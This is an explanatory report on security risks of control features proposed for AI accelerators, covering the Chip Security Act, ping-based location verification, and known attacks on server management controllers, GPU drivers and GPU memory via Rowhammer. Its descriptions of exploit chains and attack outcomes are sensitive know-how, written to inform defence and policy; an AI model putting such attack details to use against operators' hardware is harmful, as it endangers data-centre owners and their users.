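# Security risks created by control features built into AI chips

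## Control features in AI chips and who might abuse them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia designs most of the GPUs used in data centres. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved some there. Legislators and researchers have proposed control features mainly to help enforce these restrictions. Control features are functions in the chip or its firmware that let someone check, license, limit or stop the chip's use. Some researchers also want to use them to verify compliance with future international agreements on AI.

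A control feature gives someone other than the owner some power over hardware that the owner has bought and depends on. Lawmakers intend that power for a government or a chip maker, but it creates a security risk because somebody else might gain it.

### The parts of an AI server that decide what a chip obeys

A typical AI server holds eight accelerators, one or two central processors, network cards and storage. Nearly all of these parts run firmware, the low-level software stored on a device to start it and control its hardware. Because firmware runs beneath the operating system, security software that monitors the operating system can observe little of it. Wiping the disks and reinstalling everything on them also leaves the firmware in place.

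The accelerator contains a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its identity keys and checks that its firmware is genuine. It runs first when the power comes on, using code that the factory fixed in the silicon. It checks the digital signature on the next piece of firmware and refuses to load that piece if the signature is wrong. The signature is made with a signing key, a secret number used to sign the messages and updates that devices obey. The chip stores only a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. The chip maker keeps the signing key, the most powerful secret in the arrangement, normally inside a tamper-resistant machine in a guarded room. The key is not stored anywhere in the server, and the server's owner has never had it.

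The maker also gives each accelerator its own private identity key, which the chip can use to sign a statement about its identity, firmware or configuration, called an attestation. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware, signs the fingerprint together with the random number, and returns both. The verifier then checks the signature against a certificate the maker issued for that chip. The random number prevents anyone from recording an old answer and replaying it.

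The last part is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer in a server that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is off. The BMC sits on the server's main board and has its own processor and firmware, and usually its own network port. It is there for the server's owner and has nothing to do with export control, but anyone who can log in to it can already cut the power to a server full of accelerators.

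### Four things a control feature can do

Some features, such as attestation and ping-based location verification, only report information and do not change how the chip computes. Ping-based location verification estimates where a chip is from how long it takes to answer a signed challenge from servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies after time *t* is at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, or about 1,000 if the signal travelled through optical fibre, in which light is slower. A bad connection can make a chip look further away than it is, but not nearer. The chip holds the key that signs the reply, the chip maker vouches for that key, and whoever runs the servers (the maker, a government or a contractor) collects the answers.

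Other features let a chip run only while it has a valid licence, which might cover a period of time or a quantity of computing. In the strict form, called a dead-man's switch, the chip stops automatically unless it keeps receiving fresh authorisation. A government, or a chip maker acting on its instructions, has to hold the key that signs licences, because an owner who held it could license their own chips.

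A limiting feature caps a chip's speed or the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Crude versions already exist. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips than the models they were based on, and it set those caps before sale. Some proposals call for an adjustable cap, which a signed message could raise or lower after the chip has shipped. The chip maker or a licensing authority would hold the signing key.

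A remote disable command is a signed message that stops a working chip. The signing key could belong to a government, the chipmaker, or several parties who must act together to use it. Owners might also want such a command, to make stolen machines worthless. Nvidia denies that its chips contain this feature.

These categories describe what a feature currently does, which a firmware update can change. If the hardware allows it, a maker that can sign updates can in principle add a cap to a chip that previously only reported its location.

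### What exists and what remains on paper

Nvidia has built attestation into its data-centre GPUs since the H100 generation, mainly so that customers renting a GPU in someone else's data centre can check it before sending it confidential data.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an opt-in monitoring service that is a step towards location reporting. A data-centre operator installs a software agent that sends data on the GPUs' power use, errors and configuration to a portal hosted by Nvidia, where the operator can also see the machines' locations. Nvidia described the agent as read-only, meaning it cannot change a GPU's settings. Because the owner chooses whether to install the agent and can remove it, it does little to stop smugglers and adds only slightly to the owner's risk.

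Licences and adjustable limits are older ideas. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a security module on each AI chip that would check for current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. It noted that much of the necessary technology was already on the market for other purposes. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024), from the research organisation RAND, described two designs in the same month. "Offline licensing" would make a chip's operation depend on signed licences. "Fixed set" would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small, predetermined group of other chips, so that a buyer could not assemble exported chips into a supercomputer. No maker is publicly known to sell a data-centre accelerator with either design.

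The industry has given two different answers about whether chip makers could add location checks quickly. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking mandates then before Congress were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who worked on the technical side of the legislation, recalled that Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. As a cosponsor, Foster has a reason to repeat the claim, but his version is easier to believe because attestation and Fleet Intelligence already exist.

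### The Chip Security Act

These mandates come from the Chip Security Act, the closest any of these ideas has come to becoming U.S. law. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House with seven colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The bill has changed considerably since then, mostly in one direction.

AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces the bill's original text, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The Secretary also had to study further mechanisms within a year, including "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which means limiting or disabling them. The bill did not rule out a kill switch. Any further mechanism the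 Secretary judged appropriate would become compulsory within two more years.

Two months later a redraft removed both items from the list. This redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, also moved the main deadline from 180 days to one year, let inspections and company certifications count as security mechanisms, and added a clause on kill switches. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Its chairman, Brian Mast, said exporters need confidence that the chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The committee kept the one-year deadline and the optional inspections. Rehman (2026) quoted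 both provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and criticised them as too weak. The committee also kept the protection for the chips' ordinary operation. FDD Action, which was lobbying for the bill, assured members of Congress in its *Action Alert* (2026) that the required mechanisms must not affect how a chip functions.

By the summer Congress had a vehicle for the bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on the move to put three China-focused export measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Huizenga had offered the Chip Security Act for that purpose on 28 June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). This amendment sets out four ways to satisfy the requirement:

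- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all the chips;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

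"Attestation" in this list means a company's declaration about its stock, not the cryptographic statement that a chip signs. Neither these declarations nor in-person audits add anything to the chip that an attacker could enter through. Of the three named methods, only the ping needs software or firmware that answers to an outside party, and the Secretary may require different methods in different regions and from different companies. How much new attack surface (all the points at which an attacker can try to enter or influence a system) the Act would create therefore depends heavily on choices that the Commerce Department has yet to make.

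Under the June amendment, the Secretary has 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on which mechanisms to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations, and one year to issue a final rule and bring the requirement into force. A second assessment, of possible enhancements, is due within two years of enactment and then annually for three more. The Secretary may make enhancements compulsory up to two years after an assessment, so improved mechanisms might arrive about four years after the Act, as Rehman calculated from the similar March text. The requirement covers data-centre chips that go to or move within foreign countries, but not chips inside the United States. It cannot include physical changes to hardware for location checks, and the Secretary may waive it where it would unduly burden American competitiveness.

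The amendment requires an analysis of "the potential for the introduction of new vulnerabilities into the products" only as part of the two-year assessment of enhancements. By then, the first mechanisms would already have been compulsory for a year. For those first mechanisms, the Secretary has a looser duty to consult cybersecurity experts and take account of their comments.

The June amendment also contains the kill-switch clause, which is narrower than its reputation. Supporters and opponents dispute whether the Act would make chips less secure. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the Act, says it "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. Critics include the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The clause is a rule for interpreting the Act. It provides that nothing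 in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing ties a chip's operation to its location). The Act therefore can't be read as an order to impose a kill switch, but the clause doesn't prohibit chip makers from building one, and a neighbouring clause preserves the government's enforcement powers under other laws. The same sentence covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The word "meaningfully", which was not in the U.S. House of Representatives' July 2025 draft, leaves room for a small loss of security.

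The negotiated defence bill appeared on 8 December 2026 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It takes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Their report does not cover the deadlines or the kill-switch clause. The June wording is a guide to both, but negotiators may have changed either. As of 9 December, the House had not yet voted on the bill, which would then go to the Senate and the president.

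### Evasion and abuse

A control feature has two kinds of adversary. One is the owner who evades it, such as a company that has smuggled chips into a forbidden country and wants them to appear to be elsewhere. The Act's drafters worried mostly about this kind. Their rule on reporting tampering covers efforts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" the mechanism, all of which are things someone who has the chip would do to escape notice.

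The other adversary, and the subject here, is an outsider who abuses the feature against a lawful owner. It might be a hostile state, a criminal group, or an employee of the key-holding organisation acting on his own. Unlike the evader, who has the chip in his possession and as much time as he likes, the outsider usually has no physical access and must come through a network, a supplier or the holder of the keys. A successful evader harms the government whose rule he has broken, while a successful outsider harms the owner and everyone who relies on the owner's computing.

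Engineers cannot treat evasion of the controls and attacks that exploit them separately, because a defence against one can weaken the defence against the other. Suppose a location check or licence mechanism turns out to have a serious flaw. An owner who could switch the mechanism off could remove the risk within an hour. But a smuggler could switch it off too, so designers who take evasion seriously will try to prevent owners from disabling or inspecting it. The lawful owner then has to run hardware with a known flaw until the chip maker repairs it.

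## How the ordinary firmware of AI servers is attacked

Attackers can already take over or shut down an AI server that has no control feature by going through the baseboard management controller (BMC), the controller on the GPU board, the GPU's driver or the GPU's memory. The evidence is stronger for some of these routes than for others. Attackers have broken into BMCs on working servers, but the best-known attacks on GPU memory come from university laboratories.

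### The baseboard management controller

An administrator who logs in to a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can do nearly everything a technician standing at the machine could. According to *Lights Out*, a survey Moore (2026) presented at the Black Hat security conference in August, a single login lets the administrator use the server's keyboard, screen and mouse, turn its power on or off, update its firmware, and choose what it starts from. The BMC responds on the network before the operating system has started. Nvidia's eight-GPU server, the DGX H100, relies on a BMC for remote management, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

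Moore describes three routes by which an attacker can reach a BMC. An attacker on the network needs a password or a flaw in the login. An attacker with full administrator rights on the server's operating system can get in without a BMC password. The third route is through a component on the server's internal management bus, such as a counterfeit part or a second-hand expansion card, because nothing on that bus checks which device sent a message. The operating-system route matters most to clouds that rent out whole machines, since each tenant temporarily has administrator rights. In 2019 the firmware-security company Eclypsium demonstrated that altered BMC firmware could remain on such a machine from one tenant to the next, according to its *A Historic First*.

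The most serious known flaw is CVE-2024-54085 (its identifier in a public catalogue of flaws), which Eclypsium disclosed in March 2025. It affects MegaRAC, BMC software from American Megatrends (AMI) that many server makers build into their products. MegaRAC has an interface meant for the server that contains the BMC. The flaw let attackers make a request look as if it came from that server, so they didn't need to log in. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) reports that AMI rated the severity at 10.0, the maximum on the standard scale. The flaw was in versions 12.0 to 12.6 and 13.0 to 13.4, and AMI fixed it in 12.7 and 13.5.

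Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 4,110 exposed devices that appeared to run MegaRAC. This count is a poor measure of the risk, because it may include devices that already had the fix and it misses any on private networks, where operators are supposed to keep their BMCs.

Eclypsium says an intruder could use the flaw to replace firmware, install ransomware beneath the operating system, or send voltage commands that permanently destroy the hardware. The intruder could also make a server reboot over and over, with no way for its operator to stop it remotely. The attack could spread from one BMC across a management network to thousands of machines. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason to read its worst cases with some care.

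Its central claim has official support, though. On 25 June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. Federal agencies had until 16 July to fix it or stop using the affected product, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. The entry does not identify an attacker or victim, or record any use of the flaw to destroy a server.

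Attackers had been using BMCs for years by then. Moore's chronology includes the JungleSec ransomware in 2018 and the iLOBleed implant, which researchers found in 2021 in the BMCs of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers. iLOBleed had been there since about 2020 and could wipe the server's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the BMC's firmware, the implant simulated the upgrade and remained installed.

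*Breaking BMC* (Tereshkin and Zabrocki, 2023), a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, describes how Nvidia's offensive security team analysed AMI firmware without its source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. Starting with only network access to a BMC, the team used about a dozen flaws in sequence to place an implant in the server's permanent firmware storage.

Some of those flaws were basic. The firmware encrypted the stored passwords but kept the keys next to them, and it lacked protections against memory errors that modern operating systems have had for years. Nvidia reports that its team also got beyond the BMC and obtained a command line on the server's operating system without any user's password. Secure Boot, which allows only signed software to start a machine, was already off on the test server, but the team confirmed that it could use the BMC to turn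 Secure Boot off. The study is unusually good evidence because Nvidia had little to gain by exaggerating weaknesses in firmware that its own systems used. Eclypsium found another flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in the same product line after AMI had patched those Nvidia reported.

Moore's wider 2026 survey produced 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors, nine of them critical and 14 high in severity. Most are useful only to someone who already has a valid login, but four chains of flaws, in three vendors' software, need none. Before the survey, an attacker without a password could easily exploit 2.0 per cent of the remote-management devices that Moore found on the public internet. These chains raised the share to 22.9 per cent. In a sample of about 130,000 devices on companies' internal networks, it rose from 8.3 to 29.2 per cent.

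AI servers that don't use AMI's product can also be attacked. The main alternative is OpenBMC, an open-source project, and Moore names Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro and the largest cloud companies among those that build on it. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post for Moore's company runZero with the same title as his talk, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC on 15 September that allow an attacker to bypass the login and gain higher privileges.

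A single breach is more valuable to an attacker when the GPU cluster is large. Operators of GPU clouds often connect thousands of servers through shared management networks, so a compromised BMC may give an attacker a route to other machines (InfoQ, *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise*, 2026). An attacker with one stolen login can therefore reach fewer machines if the operator has divided the network well.

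### The controller on Nvidia's GPU boards

Nvidia supplies server makers with many of its data-centre GPUs already mounted on a board called the HGX, which commonly holds eight. The board has its own small computer, the HGX Management Controller (HMC), which monitors the GPUs and handles their firmware updates. The server's BMC sends instructions to the HMC. An attacker therefore usually has to take over the BMC first, and should then still have to get past the HMC's own defences.

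In 2025 Nvidia repaired two flaws that let someone with administrator access to the BMC become an administrator of the HMC as well. The first, CVE-2024-0114, affected boards with eight Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. An alert of 6 March from the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) describes this flaw and gives its severity as 8.1. The second, CVE-2025-23337, affected the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced the repair on 16 September. An intruder who succeeded might run code on the controller, stop it working, read information or tamper with data, according to the entry in the GCVE (2025) vulnerability database.

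Mondoo, a security company that republishes the scores, lists CVE-2025-23337 at only 6.7. The score is moderate because the attacker must already have administrator access to the BMC. But each flaw is scored alone, and someone who had entered through a flaw like CVE-2024-54085 would already have that access. The advisories do not report anyone combining the two flaws, which do not necessarily occur on the same machines, since server makers use different BMC software.

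An intruder who controls the HMC could disrupt a board full of GPUs, but would need another flaw, or Nvidia's signing key, to make them run altered firmware. Each GPU's root of trust still rejects firmware that lacks Nvidia's signature, whoever delivers it.

### The GPU's firmware and driver

Two kinds of privileged software manage a GPU. The driver runs in the kernel, the most powerful part of the server's operating system, where it assigns memory to each program and keeps programs apart. Firmware on a small processor inside the GPU starts the chip and manages its resources. Ordinary programs have few rights, but the attacker only needs to be able to run one, which every customer who rents a GPU can do.

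Nvidia regularly discloses flaws in its drivers. One from May 2026, CVE-2026-24187, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The driver keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, a mistake that attackers can often exploit to take control of the affected software. To exploit this flaw, an attacker must already be running code on the machine.

Researchers at the University of Toronto found a different weakness in the driver, which trusts certain data that the GPU writes into the server's main memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who controlled the GPU could falsify this data, corrupt the kernel, and gain "root", meaning full control of the server. Every driver version the researchers checked, from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, had the weakness, regardless of the GPU model. They confirmed this part of the attack on an L4, a data-centre card, but had to simulate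 the takeover of the GPU because they could not produce a real one on that card.

Much less is publicly known about attacks on the GPU's internal firmware. The Toronto researchers did not report altering that firmware or extracting the chip's identity key. Most proposed control features would depend on the firmware, the key, or both. The lack of public evidence may mean that Nvidia protects this layer well, that few outsiders have been able to study it, or both.

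### Faults in GPU memory

The Toronto group used Rowhammer, a physical weakness of memory chips, to take over a GPU. These chips store each bit as a small electric charge in cells laid out in rows. When a program reads the same rows repeatedly at high speed, charge can leak from neighboring rows, turning a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. This lets a program alter data it has no permission to change. Security researchers have known about this effect in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. In 2025 the Toronto group showed it on a GPU for the first time and used it to make an AI model less accurate.

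GPUBreach, which the group made public in April 2026, attacks the tables that record which memory belongs to which program. Nvidia's GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as the programs' data. An unprivileged program that changes a bit in the right entry can gain access to the tables and then use them to assign itself all of the card's memory.

Lin and colleagues carried out this attack on one model, the RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They read secret keys belonging to another user's program and copied the weights of a language model. By altering a single instruction in a library that many AI programs share, they cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from up to 80 per cent to zero. They then gained root access to the server through the driver. They did not establish whether the attack works against Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which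 encrypts customers' data.

Two other groups published comparable attacks that spring, but theirs worked only on servers where the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device may access, was off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the IOMMU is off by default in the BIOS. GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on, a difference the researchers stressed to reporters, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*.

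All these attacks assumed that the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits alongside the data that let these cards repair one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. Nvidia had recommended in July 2025 that owners switch it on to defend against Rowhammer. But ECC takes up about 6 per cent of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10 per cent, which gave many owners a reason to leave it off. The Toronto group found two cloud providers that rented out affected models with ECC off by default.

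In August 2026 the group published an attack that also works with ECC on. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a more intense way of reading the rows and produced up to 500 times as many bit flips as the best earlier attack. At that rate, two or three errors sometimes land in the same block, which is more than the code can repair. They tested the following cards, with ECC off on the four that proved vulnerable:

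| Card | Memory type | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 (workstation) | GDDR6 | 377,552 |
| RTX A6000 (workstation) | GDDR6 | 114,488 |
| RTX A4500 (workstation) | GDDR6 | 75,024 |
| RTX A4000 (workstation) | GDDR6 | 72,768 |
| A10, L4 and L40 (data centre) | GDDR6 | none |
| A30 (data centre) | HBM2 | none |
| A100 and H100 (data centre) | HBM | no test reported |

The researchers could switch on ECC only for the A6000, which they owned. The other cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not offer the option. On the A6000 they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error crashed every program on the card and forced a reset. If a cloud provider took 18 minutes to bring a machine back each time, the card would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

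They also gained root with ECC on, after four days of preparation and an attack that took under two minutes. With the IOMMU on as well, they needed a triple error that the card would miscorrect without detecting it, and they found only one that was suitable. Double errors were far more common. The card detects these but takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the offending program, which was long enough to take over a server with its IOMMU off.

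The attack can also wear a card out. The GPU replaces each damaged row with a spare, and after nine uncorrectable errors in one memory bank it reports itself as defective. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. The researchers present this as a way for dishonest owners to get free replacements, but an outsider could do the same to someone else's card.

None of this shows that the chips used to train the largest AI models are vulnerable. The data-centre cards that the group tested produced no bit flips. One of them, the A30, was the only card in the test with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers next to the processor. The A100 and H100 also use HBM. Nvidia's server chips from the A100 onwards can also confine an error to the program that caused it, which would make it harder to crash every user's work.

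The results do not show that these chips are safe either. A different pattern of reading might succeed where this one failed, and Nvidia suggested in a July 2025 notice that several generations might be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell. Lin and colleagues expect that triple errors would defeat the ECC on server chips too, if anyone found a way to cause them. So far, the danger has been demonstrated only for workstation cards, and it is greatest for those that a cloud company shares among customers.

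### Why repairs arrive late

A fix for BMC software passes through several companies before it reaches a server. AMI corrects its own code, each server maker adapts the correction to its models and tests it, and the operator then has to install it. When Nvidia reported its 18 vulnerabilities, AMI had to coordinate fixes across all its customers. Nvidia issued its own public notices in parallel so that owners of its systems would not have to wait for AMI's. Because other companies use AMI's code, the NVD entry for CVE-2024-54085 covers at least nine NetApp products as well as AMI's software. CISA confirmed attacks using that flaw 106 days after it became public, and set a three-week deadline that applied to federal agencies but not to private companies.

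Patching a flaw in this firmware does not always remove the risk. After Supermicro patched an earlier flaw in its BMCs, the security company Binarly examined them and found two more, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, which let malicious firmware persist on the server. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* quotes Binarly as saying that the new flaws were "even worse" and that they affected AI data centres.

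Operators also leave available patches uninstalled. The attackers behind iLOBleed used a flaw that HP had patched four years earlier, according to Ars Technica. This happens partly because companies often treat the BMC as part of the hardware, so neither the infrastructure team nor the security team takes clear responsibility for it. Moore calls the result "under-monitored, under-patched" in TechSpot's report on his survey. AI operators have another reason to delay maintenance that requires a restart, since a training run can last for weeks and cost millions of dollars.

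Some weaknesses have no patch. IPMI, an older protocol for remote management, requires a BMC to send a value derived from the account's password before the other side has proved its identity. An attacker can then guess passwords against that value offline, as fast as the attacker's own computers allow. Researchers described the problem in 2013, and a BMC that follows the standard still has it. Moore found that 24,129 of the 40,634 internet-facing devices that answered IPMI disclosed the value. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports a separate count from July 2026, which found 24,650 out of 36,872. Owners can switch IPMI off or keep it on an isolated network, but they cannot repair it. Rowhammer has no patch either, because it arises from the memory chips themselves.

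Isolating servers can also delay repairs. Banks, armed forces and others run some servers "air-gapped", with no connection to outside networks. In a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a contractor for one such site in the financial sector asked whether it had to install the May 2026 driver repair, given that an attacker would already need to be on the machine. The site had A100, H100, L4 and L40S cards running five different driver versions, and the contractor did not know which versions contained the flaw. Dell, which made the servers, had sent the contractor to Nvidia, but the contractor had no support contract with Nvidia. Any update would have to be transferred offline and go through formal change control, so the contractor wanted to know exactly what was necessary before scheduling the work. The air gap makes the flaw harder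 to reach, but the servers stay vulnerable for longer to anyone who gets inside.

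## What a control feature adds for an attacker to exploit

Every control feature needs code that reads messages from outside, keys that prove who sent them, and a channel that carries them. Some features must also observe or change what the chip is doing, and most create records that the scheme's operator keeps. A feature meant to stop smugglers must also be hard to remove. Today's AI servers already contain many of these parts, but the server's owner mostly decides who may use them.

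### Code that reads messages from outside

In a location check, the incoming message can be as simple as a random number of fixed length, and the outgoing message is a signature. A licence carries more, such as the chip's identity, an expiry date or an amount of computing, and perhaps conditions on use. Each extra field needs more code, which may contain mistakes.

Signatures reduce this risk without removing it. The chip must read part of a message before it can check the signature, so an attacker without the signing key can still send it malformed data. If the code mishandles that data, the attacker may be able to run instructions on the processor that reads it. The harm depends on that processor's privileges. A location agent that runs as an ordinary program on the server would give an intruder fairly little access, but code that runs beside the root of trust might let an intruder use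 the chip's identity key or stop the chip.

Nvidia's GPUs already run privileged code to answer attestation requests and check updates, but those messages normally come through the owner's driver or management controller. A control feature adds routine messages from an outside party. How much new privileged code it needs depends partly on what regulators accept. The March text of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes, would accept a mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a purely physical one.

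### Keys in the chip and at the authority

The chip's identity key should never leave the chip, which sends out only signatures. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access may be able to extract the key. That person could then answer as that chip from anywhere. A smuggler would do this to hide a chip. An outsider who obtained a chip during shipping or repair could instead answer from a forbidden country to make its lawful owner look like a smuggler. The damage would be limited because each chip has its own key. Tee and Happel propose recognising a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware, and they re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. Their method would make the stored key unnecessary for location checks but leave the other parts of the control feature in place.

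An authority's key is far more dangerous to lose, because a thief could use it to send valid orders to every chip that holds the matching public key. Licences, adjustable limits and disable commands need such a key, but location checks do not. The servers that run location checks might sign their requests so that chips can reject requests from anyone else, but a thief with that signing key could only request responses from the chips.

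Nvidia's firmware signing key already has at least this much power, since its holder can change what a chip does. A separate control key gives attackers a second target, possibly at an organisation with less practice in guarding such secrets. A chip maker signs firmware only occasionally and can keep its key offline in between, but a licensing authority might have to sign renewals for many chips throughout the year, probably on computers that accept requests from the chips' owners. Quorum signing, which requires several independent key holders to sign, would make theft harder.

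### A channel out of the data centre

A data-centre GPU has no internet connection of its own. Its messages travel through the server that contains it, and careful operators keep much of that equipment off the public internet. Chips already transmit a great deal of data about their temperature and power use, which is why CAIS Action Fund argues that location reporting is technically viable. By default, that data goes to the operator's own monitoring tools, whereas a control feature would send data to someone else.

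Either the chip or the outside server can start the exchange, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. If the chip starts it, the data centre's firewall can continue to refuse all incoming connections. If the server starts it, the operator has to allow some incoming connections, and a flaw in the software that handles them could let an attacker into the network. When the connection fails, a chip that only reports its location keeps working but looks suspicious, while one that needs a licence may eventually stop working.

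Many data centres already have such a channel. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). It uses data about the server and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised locations (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). The H100 can also sign attestations, but Fleet Intelligence supports them only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs.

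### Ping-based location verification, step by step

A complete ping-based system would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator of the system sets up "landmark" servers at known places, near enough to the approved data centres to give useful readings.
2. A registry records each chip's identity, its buyer and where it should be.
3. A landmark sends a fresh random number to the data centre and starts a clock. Software on the AI server passes the number to the chip.
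4. The chip signs the number with its identity key, and the AI server returns the signature.
5. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the maker's certificate for that chip.
6. The operator converts the time into a maximum distance, which gives a circle around the landmark. With several landmarks, the chip must be where the circles overlap.
7. A reporting server compares the result with the registry and flags any chip that appears to be out of place. The operator repeats the check from time to time, because chips can move.

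If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid answer after one millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres. That area includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia but is more than a thousand kilometres from China, so this one reading shows that the chip is not in China. Finding the right city requires more landmarks and a good estimate of ordinary network delays. In optical fibre, every tenth of a millisecond of unexplained delay adds about 10 kilometres to the estimated distance.

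An outsider could disrupt the location check without breaking into a chip. They could slow a data centre's connection, making all its chips look further away than they are, or break into the registry and change the chips' registered locations so that honest owners fail the check. If the system only reports failures, the owner faces a false accusation and perhaps an investigation. But IAPS also discusses "region locking", in which a chip that cannot prove its location loses some or all of its functions, so the same interference could shut down an honest owner's computing.

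The most thorough comparison of the alternatives is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise said in an interview with Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Inspections by post or video, inventory software, GPS and methods based on the surrounding network all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. GPS, for example, is far more precise than a ping, but IAPS notes that its signals are cheap to fake.

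The two methods that passed, pings and inspections, expose the owner to very different risks. An inspection leaves the chip untouched, although it still produces records. But inspections cost the enforcer more. In the more than 10 million scenarios CSET simulated, they never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET recommends using pings as the main method and inspections to follow up leads.

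### Whether location checks would expose sensitive sites

In a ping-based check, the chip answers a particular server, and the verifier learns which chip answered, when, from what network address, and how far away it could be at most. Some object that such checks would broadcast the locations of sensitive sites, such as data centres used by armed forces, but the ping itself does not do this.

The distance estimate is also imprecise. IAPS puts the accuracy of this kind of method at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the calculation and other conditions. CSET puts it at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, too coarse to tell nearby data centres apart reliably, according to Voltgrid News. A circle with a 32-kilometre radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Singapore.

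The registry would reveal much more, because it would have to record where each chip is supposed to be. Without that record, a verifier can't tell whether a chip is in the wrong place. CSET recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times. The role could go to chip designers, trusted third parties or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls. Today this knowledge is scattered. Feldgoise told Tavenner that chip designers often sell through server makers, distributors and resellers instead of directly to users. A central registry would help investigators by bringing the information together, but it would also let a thief steal all of it in one break-in.

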